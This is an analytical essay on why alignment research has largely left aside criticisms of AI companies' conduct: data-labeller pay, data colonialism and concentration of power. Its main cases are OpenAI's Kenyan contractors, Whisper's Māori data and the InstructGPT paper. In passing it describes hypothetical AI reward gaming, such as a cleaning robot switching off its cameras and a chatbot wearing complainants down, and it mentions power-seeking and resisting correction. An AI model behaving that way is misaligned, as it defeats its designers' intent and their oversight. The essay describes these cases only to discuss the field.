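# Why alignment research has said little about the conduct of AI companies

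## The criticisms of AI companies and the field they were addressed to

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals or values that their designers, users or society intend. It belongs to a wider research community, AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, above all the loss of human control over it. Since the late 2010s, critics have accused the companies that build AI of exploiting the people who prepare their training data, taking data from the public in a colonial way, and concentrating too much power in a few hands. Many of these critics belong to AI ethics, the research community concerned with fairness, accountability, labour and the social effects of AI systems in use. Alignment researchers have engaged at length with criticisms of how AI models behave but have said much less about the conduct of the companies, although many of them work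 there.

### What alignment researchers do and who pays them

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, describe the technical problem as a gap between a system's ideal specification, which is what its developer wants it to do, and its revealed specification, which is what it actually does. Alignment researchers try to find and close this gap. Suppose a company wants satisfied customers and trains a complaints chatbot to close as many complaints as possible. A chatbot that wears people down until they give up will score well without satisfying them.

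Much of the training that narrows this gap depends on human judgement. Companies pay people to write sample answers and rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce answers more like the higher-rated ones. This is one form of data work, the paid labelling, rating, writing and filtering of text and images used to train AI models.

The largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own alignment teams, which they fund from sales and investors' money. Other researchers work at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, at universities, or at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Outside the companies, much of the funding comes from private donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that chooses causes by comparing how large, neglected and solvable problems are. Governments pay for their own institutes and some university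 work.

AI ethics relies more on universities and advocacy organisations, but some of its critics have worked at AI companies. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac were at DeepMind when they wrote *Decolonial AI* with Marie-Therese Png of the University of Oxford. They published it as their personal view.

### The people who label the data

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri popularised the term "ghost work" for the hidden human labour behind automated services. Mohamed and colleagues use the term to accuse companies of buying annotation where labour law is weak, paying very low rates and giving little thought to working conditions or support. They argue that many of these workers live in formerly colonised countries because firms can move work across borders to profit from inequalities that colonial rule left behind. They also grant that the work brings economic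 development and flexible hours.

The best-known case appeared in TIME in January 2023. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) described how OpenAI had made ChatGPT less offensive. An earlier model, GPT-3, had learned from text scraped off the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI built a system to detect such text and filter it out before it reached users. The system needed labelled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail.

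OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2, depending on seniority and performance. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but Perrigo gives $1.52 an hour as the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. The comparison is rough because the labellers' figures are after tax and he does not specify whether the receptionist's is. He worked from hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and from interviews with four workers. Sama's account of the pay differs fairly little from his. It replied that its staff could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, without specifying which jobs paid the higher sums, and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

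The two sides disagree more about conditions, and the evidence there is mostly their own conflicting accounts. Three workers said the load was 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. All four workers described lasting mental harm and called the counselling sessions rare and unhelpful. Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

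OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. On this view, OpenAI bought a service at several times the local wage, and the contractor decided how to divide the money. A critic can reply that if OpenAI could choose the passages, it could also have written terms on pay and care into the contracts. Cost is also a weak excuse, because the three contracts came to about $200,000, and by the time the article appeared OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion with investors.

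Sama ended the arrangement eight months early, in February 2022. It had begun a pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under US law, and said it withdrew after seeing what the instructions covered. OpenAI called the request for illegal material a miscommunication. Managers told the staff that they no longer wanted to expose them to such content. The workers' grievance was about the terms of the work, and one recalled the staff's reply that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Most of the three dozen or so workers moved to lower-paid work and lost a monthly bonus of about $70. Others lost their jobs.

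An earlier investigation by Perrigo into Sama's work for Facebook led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*.

This criticism is different from the more familiar worry that AI will take people's jobs. Companies do study job loss. Researchers at OpenAI published an estimate in 2023 of how many American jobs language models might affect, and since 2025 Anthropic has published figures on which occupations' tasks people bring to its models. But job loss is an effect of the product on other employers' workers, so a company can study it closely without looking at what its own contractors pay their workers.

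### Data as a colonial resource

Nick Couldry, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, are the main proponents of the thesis that taking data from people for profit continues colonial patterns of extraction. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, say they do not mean "colonialism" as a metaphor. They argue that, over the long run, historic colonialism took resources, made the taking seem normal, and so supplied the wealth on which industrial capitalism grew. Companies, they say, now arrange social life so that it produces data, through platforms, devices and workplace monitoring. They call the resulting ties between people and institutions "data relations". Once these ties are routine, the data look like a natural material that is there to collect, as land once looked to colonisers, and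 nobody asks who agreed to the collection.

Couldry and Mejias concede that dispossession through apps differs from conquest in mode, intensity and scale, and they base the comparison on the function that dispossession serves. They argue that reforming a few rogue firms or deleting an app would not be enough, and they want data extraction regulated across society. Their target is much wider than the AI industry, since the "social quantification sector" they describe also includes Netflix, Uber and data brokers.

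Mohamed and colleagues brought the argument to AI under the name "algorithmic coloniality". One of their examples is the testing of software on people whose governments are least able to object. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, developed its election tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections. It chose these countries partly because their data protection was weaker than Britain's, and it intended to use the tools later in Britain and the United States. Mohamed and colleagues also warn that the theory's division of the world into centres of power and peripheries can reduce real lives to a contest between the West and the rest, and can tempt scholars to speak on behalf of the oppressed.

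One case that directly involves an AI developer concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 hours, about 0.2 per cent, were in Māori. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, written for Papa Reo, a project that builds language technology for Māori, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build on the data and release the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted these questions on his blog. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru compared data to land and warned that peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised". OpenAI did not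 respond to the Foundation's request for comment.

The critics were open to the technology. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, had built its own speech recognition for the language, and its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that generative AI could help revive it. His complaint was about who decides how the language's data is used, and Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. OpenAI's profit from Whisper is indirect, because it gave the model away, and the law on using scraped material was a grey area in 2023. But the criticism depends on little more than the view that a community should have a say over recordings of its own language, which someone can hold even if they find the word "colonialism" excessive.

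### Power in a few companies

Concentration of power here means the gathering of economic, political or technical control in a few companies or people. Meredith Whittaker left Google in 2019 and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Her paper *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few large technology firms, not from scientific breakthroughs. Researchers who want to work on modern AI therefore depend on those firms, which gives the firms influence over what universities study and what the public learns about the companies. Whittaker compares this to the US military's hold on American science during the Cold War, when academics suffered for their dissent, and says that technology companies are now working to silence and sideline their critics.

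Whittaker's premise about breakthroughs is open to dispute. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* cites the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind ChatGPT, as an important innovation that came out of basic research. But its creators worked at Google, and the industry put it to use almost at once. The example weakens her account of why AI advanced but supports her conclusion about who controls it.

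The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Whittaker co-founded, updated the argument in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Its account begins around 2012, when it became clear that researchers could greatly improve models by applying more data and computing power to existing algorithms. Large firms already had both, and they hired the people who knew how to use them. In 2023 it had seemed that newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic might challenge these firms' dominance. Two years later, AI Now found much the same companies in the lead, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. This matters for alignment research because both newcomers employ alignment teams. AI Now's list of leading firms is entirely American, so it is a poor guide to competition from China. The institute also doubted that the business would ever be profitable, but argued that the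 danger to society remains "whether or not the technology even works well".

### Criticising the model and criticising the company

The AI Now Institute urges readers to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. This is a firm-directed criticism, meaning that it targets what an AI company does, owns or controls, whatever its model outputs. A model-directed criticism targets a model's behaviour or the values it reflects.

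A chatbot might be criticised for favouring Western values, and its maker for underpaying the people who rate its answers. Engineers might fix the first problem by retraining the model on more varied judgements, without any change in the company's ownership or contracts. Retraining would not fix the second, because the raters would be just as badly paid if the chatbot's answers were faultless. The complaint about pay could still become one about the model's quality, if someone argues that tired, underpaid raters make careless judgements. The company could then address it with better quality checks and no rise in pay.

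Critics often complain about AI models and AI companies together. Taiuru worried that generative AI would teach false Indigenous histories, a complaint about models, and that Māori would lose control of their data, a complaint about the companies that collect it. In one line on AI safety in *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed and colleagues ask both whose values AI systems represent and who has the power to define those values and build them in.

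Alignment researchers readily took up the first half of that line. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared a language model's answers with survey responses from people in many countries to see whose opinions the answers resembled. The same year, OpenAI paid ten outside teams to test democratic methods for deciding how its models should behave. It is hard to name a comparable body of alignment work on what raters earn, whose consent a company needs before it trains on a community's language, or whether a handful of firms should own the systems researchers are trying to align.

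The industry did address these subjects to some extent. Perrigo notes that the Partnership on AI, a coalition to which OpenAI belongs, has written about the precarious conditions of data workers. Spokespeople for OpenAI and Sama also answered his questions. Alignment researchers left the matter largely to them, even though the Kenyan labellers were doing safety work and Mohamed and colleagues had put their question to the field in its own terms.

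## What counts as sidestepping, and how to tell the explanations apart

Researchers who leave a criticism to others may be avoiding it or sensibly dividing the work. The difference matters here because, if alignment researchers had answered the critics of AI companies and the critics had disliked the answers, there would be no silence to explain.

### Five responses to a criticism

Suppose a critic tells a team of alignment researchers that the people who rate their model's answers are paid too little. The team can agree and raise the pay, reject the criticism with reasons, ignore it, declare it out of scope, turn it into a technical question or pass it to another team. Sidestepping means leaving the criticism unanswered. One test is whether the response, if everything in it were true, would give the critic a reason to drop or change the complaint.

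Rejecting a criticism with reasons passes this test. A researcher might reply that $2 an hour is a good wage where the raters live, and give local figures. The researcher may be wrong, but the critic can check the figures and argue back.

Ignoring a criticism is clearly sidestepping, but it is hard to prove, because every paper leaves out most topics and the researchers may never have heard the criticism. Proving it takes some evidence that they knew of the criticism, or that it concerned something they did themselves. An engineer who studies brakes does not owe readers an account of wages at the car factory, but one who hired workers for the study may owe them an account of what those workers were paid.

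Declaring a criticism out of scope also leaves it unanswered. This can be reasonable, because nobody can study everything, and declaring it openly at least tells readers that the question exists. It becomes a problem when every team draws the same boundary. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) suggests that technical researchers may be tempted to think that the harms it links to large technology companies are outside their purview or too big to tackle. The four writers, who work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, draw on their experience in the field and did not survey their colleagues.

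Turning a complaint into a technical question is harder to classify. Researchers who hear that raters earn too little might study whether underpaid raters make worse judgements. This could help the raters if it gave the company a reason to pay more. But if the study found that underpaid raters judge just as well, the complaint about pay would still stand, and the researchers would have sidestepped it by answering a different question.

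Whether passing on a criticism counts as sidestepping depends on what the recipient does with it. If a research team refers the critic to the department that sets pay, and the department replies, the criticism has been answered. OpenAI's statement that Sama was responsible for the pay and mental health care of its Kenyan workers is a mixed case. Sama did reply to Perrigo with its own figures, but only OpenAI could explain what its contracts required of Sama.

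### The InstructGPT paper

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a now obsolete forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper is a good test case because the researchers, who were members of OpenAI's alignment team and their colleagues, hired the data labellers themselves and wrote about them at some length. They started from GPT-3, which often failed to do what users asked, and trained it on labellers' sample answers to prompts and on their rankings of the model's own answers. To use the rankings, they trained a second model to predict them, then adjusted GPT-3 to give answers that the second model predicted labellers would rank highly. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. Their judgements were therefore both the target of the training and the main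 measure of its success.

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants took a screening test that included, among other things, flagging sexual, violent or otherwise sensitive text. The researchers looked for people who agreed with the researchers' labels at least about 75 per cent of the time. Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent of the answers on nationality and Americans 17 per cent, and about three quarters of respondents were under 35.

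The Kenyan workers Perrigo described were a different group from the InstructGPT labellers and labelled text for a separate filter. The two projects overlapped, since Sama delivered its last batch to OpenAI in the month the InstructGPT paper appeared, but we can't infer what the InstructGPT labellers earned from Perrigo's pay figures.

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their labellers, who agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. They had also aligned it to their own preferences, because they wrote the labelling instructions and settled the hard cases. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts for the later stages of training, and the first names on the customer waitlist were OpenAI employees. The paper did not claim that any of these groups was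 the right source of preferences. It described aligning one system to everyone at once as impossible, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. A critic may find this inadequate, but it is a frank and direct answer to the question of whose values the model reflects.

The paper contains much less about the labellers as workers. In a satisfaction survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed or strongly agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. This is evidence in OpenAI's favour, but it is limited because fewer than half of the labellers replied and the question came from the people who had hired them. The paper's account of the labellers gives no hourly rate, no working hours beyond a remark that they worked full-time, and no contract terms. It also describes no support for people who had to read disturbing text, although OpenAI had chosen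 labellers partly for their skill at recognising such text and later had them rate answers to toxic prompts.

Elsewhere, the paper treats pay as a possible influence on the data, noting that the labellers' preferences may reflect the fact that they received their instructions as part of "a paid job". It also argues that alignment is cheap, since collecting the data and running the training cost a fraction of what it cost to build GPT-3. In support, it gives computing figures of 60 units for the final stage of training the largest model and 3,640 for GPT-3. It gives no figures for the cost of the labellers, although it explains that, to save money, usually only one labeller judged each comparison.

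The paper mentions the concentration of power in only one sentence. It says that a company can guard against misuse by keeping a model on its own servers, but that this can mean less transparency and "increased centralization of power".

This is a mild case of sidestepping. Ouyang and colleagues could not have replied to Perrigo's article, which came out ten months after their paper. But Gray and Suri had published their book on ghost work in 2019, and Mohamed and colleagues had applied the criticism to AI in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues cite neither. They probably knew something of the debate, because they thank Kate Crawford for feedback, and her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) has a chapter on labour. They also thank their labellers by name, which few critics of hidden labour would fault. They asked the workers whether the pay was fair and published the answer, but withheld the pay figure that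 readers would need to judge for themselves.

### What later papers report about data workers

A month later, researchers at Anthropic were slightly more specific in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They wrote that they had tried to pay everyone "significantly above the minimum wage in California", a figure readers can look up. They relied on about 30 regular workers, half from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people are paid by the task. They raised the rate for tasks that took longer and often paid bonuses to people held up by technical faults. They observed that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations, so here too pay mattered partly for its effect on the data.

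Anthropic's later product documents describe contractors, rather than the researchers, as managing data workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, quotes the document for Claude 3 (2024), which describes several outside platforms as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on Anthropic's projects. The Claude 4 document contains a similar statement. The comparison with 2022 is imperfect, because a research paper describes one experiment and a product document covers a whole production process. As with Sama, whether this shift is sidestepping depends on what the contractor discloses and what the company demands of it.

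*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human ratings, also referred questions of pay to its suppliers, but with more detail. It says that Scale AI set rates according to the project, the skills required and regional living costs, showed them to workers on its platform, and ran a hotline for anonymous complaints. It gives no pay figure. Five months earlier, the journalist Stephen Council had reported accusations of widespread wage theft against Scale AI. The accusations are unproven, but a supplier's description of its own pay policy cannot settle them. The paper handled the mental strain of the work better, because its researchers removed profanity and harmful or illegal content before the annotators saw anything.

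*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Council's article, along with Perrigo's and a CBS report on Kenyan data workers. Going by its title, the paper is about bias in the data, so a study of data quality is citing reporting on labour conditions.

Some papers give exact pay rates. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of the models that predict human preferences, reports hiring three postgraduates at $0.05 per item, with each item expected to take 20 seconds. That comes to $9 an hour if the estimate was right, and $4.50 if the work took twice as long. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), on the same kind of model, describes the pay as "competitive, adequate compensation aligned with local labor costs" but gives no figure or location, so a reader cannot check the claim.

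Some researchers also took up the labour criticism directly. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of methods for training language models on human feedback, covers Perrigo's findings, the warning that low pay in poorer regions can be exploitative, and research on psychological harm to content moderators. It also repeats a call for academics who use crowdworkers to submit their studies for ethical review. The discussion is brief, but it appeared within months of Perrigo's article.

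In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a set of papers labelled by hand, the model matched the agreed labels about as well as two people matched each other. Authors often reported how they had recruited their annotators and how much text the annotators had labelled. They often omitted pay, training and social background, especially in studies that evaluate models, although reporting improved over the period. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want authors to report pay, partly because readers need it to assess whether the labels are valid.

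This audit is useful as a baseline because it covers language research in general, of which alignment is only a part. If researchers across the discipline often leave out what they paid, the missing wage in the InstructGPT paper is weak evidence of anything specific to alignment research or to OpenAI.

Some machine learning researchers study the companies themselves. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of disclosure. One item covers the pay, location and protections of the people who produce a developer's largest sources of human-made data. In the first edition, in 2023, all ten companies were opaque about data labour. Disclosure improved in 2024, partly because several companies clarified that they used no human labour for their training data. The index's average score fell from 58 to about 41 in 2025, though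 the team had made several items harder to satisfy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, 30 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Few people would call the index alignment research, but it shows that technically trained researchers can study the conduct of companies with the methods they already use.

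### What each explanation predicts

The InstructGPT paper fits several explanations. Its authors worked for OpenAI, which would explain why they did not publish what OpenAI paid labellers. The paper also defines alignment as training a model to act in accordance with the user's intentions, and that definition does not cover labellers' wages, whoever the employer is. Telling the explanations apart requires finding cases where they predict different things.

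| Explanation | Why researchers would say little | What one should then find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | The field's central question concerns what a model does, so the conduct of its maker falls outside | The same silence in companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes | Researchers who share the definition do much more firm-directed work in some institutions than in others |
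| Employment and company money | Criticism of an employer or sponsor is costly | Outsiders do more firm-directed work than company staff, and people change their subjects when they move | Staff and outsiders write about the same things, and people who move keep their subjects |
| Philanthropic funding | Researchers propose what grant-makers will support | Topics follow the grant-maker, whoever the employer is | People with different funders choose the same topics |
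| Priority of catastrophic risk | Harm on the scale of mass death or extinction seems more urgent | Researchers neglect all present harms, and take up concentration of power once someone ties it to catastrophe | Researchers study the present harms that models cause but neglect those that companies cause |
| Separation from AI ethics | The critics publish and meet elsewhere, so their arguments do not arrive | People who work in both fields carry the criticisms across | Such people exist, and the criticisms still do not spread |

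The explanation from problem definition can only be tested among people who share the definition. Researchers at a university centre for AI ethics that publishes on labour start from a different question, so the centre is not a counterexample. The explanation from catastrophe predicts that researchers will neglect present harms of every kind. Ouyang and colleagues measured toxic and biased answers, so a concern with catastrophe cannot be the whole reason why they wrote so little about wages.

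Predictions about how employment affects what researchers publish are hard to test because of selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who joins them. Suppose 20 of 100 alignment researchers care about data workers' pay and all 20 prefer to stay at universities, while companies hire 50 of the other 80. Even if no manager ever blocked a paper, company staff would publish nothing on pay and university staff would publish a fair amount, which is the same pattern that pressure from employers would produce.

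Following individuals who change jobs is a better test because it compares the same people before and after. But people may move because their interests have already changed, and a new job brings new duties. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, took no further part in it after he started at Google in October 2025. Avoiding a conflict of interest is a good reason to step back, and people can do so without having changed their minds or been threatened. Still, if many critics of AI companies took jobs at them and stepped back for this reason, fewer people would be left to criticise the companies.

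### Why the causes can combine

More than one of the five explanations can be true, and one cause can produce another. For example, a donor who fears a catastrophe might pay for a student's training, and the student might then join an AI company and define alignment there the way they were taught. Funding, the priority given to catastrophe, employment and problem definition would all have shaped that career, so it would be arbitrary to name one as the reason the person never wrote about wages.

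Two causes can also each be enough to produce the silence on their own. For example, a researcher might leave a company for a non-profit whose donors care only about extinction, and still not write about data workers. This would not show that the company had no influence, because the donors' priorities may have replaced the company's influence. A test that removes one cause at a time can therefore make every cause seem to have no effect.

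The mix of explanations may also differ from one criticism to the next. A researcher may leave out data work because it does not fit the definition of alignment, but avoid the concentration of power because discussing it would mean criticising their employer. So the evidence has to be weighed separately for each criticism.

### Why a motive alone is not evidence

A company might have a motive to keep its researchers quiet about pay, but that does not show that the motive caused their silence. Nearly everyone in this debate has a motive of some kind. Researchers in AI ethics, for example, build careers on criticizing companies, and that does not make their criticism false.

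The InstructGPT paper shows why it is risky to infer too much from motives. OpenAI had reasons not to disclose that its model reflected its own researchers' preferences, that its early customers came from its employees' networks, and that its way of releasing models could centralise power, yet its employees published all three. Someone predicting the paper's contents from the company's interests alone would have been wrong on these points. They would have been right that the paper omits the labelers' wage, but other language researchers often leave that out too.

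A theory that appeals to motive can also be impossible to refute. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think AI researchers often overlook the influence of large technology companies, probably because those companies are everywhere in the field. They also treat the companies' published guidelines on responsible AI as an attempt to shape the debate. Either claim could be true, but if silence and speech both count as signs of company influence, no observation could count against the theory.

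Anticipatory self-censorship, or not starting work because one expects trouble, makes the problem worse because it leaves no rejected draft behind and looks from outside like a lack of interest. Evidence for it has to come from other sources, such as internal publication rules, testimony from people who have left, or a change in what a person writes about after a move.

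## How alignment research defines its problem

Alignment researchers may have written little about AI companies because their field's question leaves the subject out, without anyone having to discourage them. They ask whether an AI system does what its principal intends or values. Economists use "principal" for a person or organisation that hands a task to someone else, whom they call the agent. The question does not cover the principal's own conduct. If this explanation is right, criticism of a company falls outside alignment research, and a researcher at a university has no more reason to take it up than one at OpenAI.

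A chatbot can clearly do exactly what its maker wants, however little the maker pays its raters. But this explains why alignment research has said little about company conduct only if researchers keep to the questions their definition of alignment covers. Academics often write about things outside their speciality, so this assumption needs evidence too.

### From accidents to intentions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two principal-agent problems in building an advanced AI, which John Danaher explained in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The first is between the project's sponsors and the engineers they hire, who may not act in the sponsors' interests. Bostrom thought this could be difficult but was not unusual. The second, which he called the control problem, is between the engineers and the AI. He concentrated on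 it because it was new and failure could threaten human existence. Neither problem covers what the sponsors do to everyone else, such as exploiting workers, which they could do even if the engineers and the AI obeyed them perfectly.

Two years later, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley brought the subject closer to everyday machine learning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, in which a system built to meet its designer's objective does something harmful and unexpected. Their main example was an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for moving a box, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its cameras. The researchers chose five such problems, partly because it was already possible to run experiments on them.

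Amodei and colleagues said openly that they were leaving out privacy, fairness, economics and policy. They strongly supported work on these topics and, near the end, listed them among those other researchers were studying. The list doesn't include the pay of data workers or the ownership of AI companies, although its "policy" entry covers the economic consequences of machine learning. Their definition of an accident excludes much of this anyway, because a company that knowingly pays its labellers little gets the result it planned.

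Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested this framework against real failures. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and by Raji and Dobbe's account investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". So even when researchers study accidents, they can miss the cause if they look only at the machine's design.

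Raji and Dobbe also wrote about "harms of production", which come from building a model rather than from what the model does. Their examples include low pay for annotators who label graphic material, and the use of millions of people's faces to build facial recognition. They objected that the usual framework assumes a benevolent designer. Their critique uses the vocabulary of AI safety to respond directly to the definition, and it includes the complaint about data work.

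Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and later led OpenAI's alignment team, supplied the narrower definition that many researchers now use. The computer scientist Jessica Dai, in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), traces it to a post he published in 2018. An AI has "intent alignment" if it is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Christiano compared such an AI to a well-meaning human assistant, who might buy apples for someone who prefers oranges and still count as aligned, because the mistake was about the person's tastes. The definition does not address whether the person ought to have the fruit.

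Other researchers were already using "alignment" more broadly, for the whole problem of making advanced AI turn out well. Christiano preferred the narrow sense partly because he thought the broad one included less urgent problems. When another researcher objected that this made those problems look unimportant, he agreed that a definition was a bad way to set priorities and said he should not have given that reason. He kept the narrow sense because he wanted to discuss and solve the narrower problem separately.

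Researchers who use the narrow sense often warn against expecting too much of alignment. Ajeya Cotra says in her blog post *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* that even perfect alignment would mean only that AI systems don't want to disregard their designers' intentions, and that the designers could still use the systems badly.

### What a model can be trained to do

A related explanation is that criticisms of companies are hard to turn into experiments. Engineers train a model by adjusting it to raise a score they compute from its outputs. A benchmark is a score they use only for measurement. Researchers can easily take up a criticism if they can restate it as a score.

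One example is the question of whose preferences a model reflects. Suppose a company has 100 raters, 80 in country X and 20 in country Y. When they compare two answers, 90 per cent of the raters in X prefer answer A, but only 20 per cent of those in Y do, so 76 of the 100 prefer A. The model that predicts raters' choices, as in InstructGPT, scores each answer so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. Here the difference is ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15 in favour of A, and training pushes the chatbot towards A.

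Now suppose a critic points out that 70 per cent of the chatbot's users live in Y. The engineers can weight the raters to match. The share preferring A becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, which is 0.41, and the gap becomes ln(0.41/0.59), or about −0.36. The criticism has changed the model, because training now pushes the chatbot towards B. But the engineers can't use this arithmetic to decide whether they should weight people by use, by population or in some other way.

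Criticism of who owns a model is different, because no change to the model can answer it. If a company sold its chatbot to a public trust overnight, the chatbot would give the same answers the next morning, and any scores computed from those answers would be the same too. Engineers could train the chatbot to speak against monopolies, but that would not change who owns it.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers set out their strategy for AI that matches people across most tasks. They concentrated on misuse and misalignment and left out "structural risks", which arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. They wrote that this category was much bigger and that each risk in it often needs its own approach, though much of their technical work would also be relevant to it. Concentration of power would probably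 count as a structural risk, but low pay for the people who rate AI outputs would not, since an identifiable company decides it.

Measuring pay is also easier than training away ownership. The Foundation Model Transparency Index already scores developers on what they disclose about pay. Tractability therefore better explains why papers on training models omit pay than why papers on evaluating models do.

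Alignment researchers have worked on other subjects despite their difficulty. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected 576 papers that cited at least one of four influential papers, including InstructGPT, and annotated by hand the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Most of the 94 did not define human values and relied heavily on people's preferences between answers as a stand-in. Human values are surely harder to define than a fair wage, yet researchers found something they could measure and carried on. They could have done the same for labour conditions, by measuring hourly pay as a share of the local median wage, had they thought it part of their job.

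### Turning the definition on the companies

The field's concepts fit companies quite well. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) counts as an agent anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals, including businesses, whose goal may be to sell a product for profit. One can then treat the public as the principal and ask how well a company serves it. Profit is a rough proxy for public benefit, as the absence of visible mess is for a clean office. Companies gather money, computing power and political influence, which alignment researchers would call power-seeking in an AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days. Researchers who want AI systems to accept correction from their overseers would worry about a system that resisted correction in this way.

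Some alignment researchers have themselves compared companies to misaligned AI. Others have objected that the comparison applies equally to an individual safety researcher, who also needs money and has values that don't represent humanity. But a company has vastly more money and power, so a small mismatch between its goals and the public's can do much more harm. The comparison shows that alignment concepts can be used to criticise companies. It is less helpful for finding remedies, since nobody can retrain a company as engineers retrain a model, and it suits complaints about power better than complaints about wages.

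*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the idea to the economy, on the grounds that AI developed in pursuit of endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. This much larger claim would make alignment depend on reforming economies.

A more modest change is to ask who the principal is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three ways in which a system can be misaligned. Its objective may be wrong, people may be unable to see what it is doing, or it may serve one group of people at the expense of another. The third, which LaCroix calls the "principals axis", covers both the developers and companies that have a share in a system and the people it affects. A system could therefore meet its maker's goals perfectly and still be misaligned for the people it affects. LaCroix concludes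 that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, and says his framework brings power and labour relations into view.

Under LaCroix's definition, Māori speakers could be principals of a speech recogniser trained on their language, and their objections would be about alignment. It is less clear that the definition covers the pay of the people who labelled the data, unless building a system counts as part of what the system does. LaCroix presented the paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where labour and power are common topics. The paper therefore shows that a wider definition is available, but it is weak evidence about whether AI safety researchers will adopt it.

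Korinek and Balwit had made a similar distinction earlier. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society. In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It works, and he leaves it unchanged when he learns that it is making politics more polarised. Better engineering won't solve this, because the system already does what Mark wants. Korinek and Balwit suggest using social norms, laws and markets to influence Mark instead.

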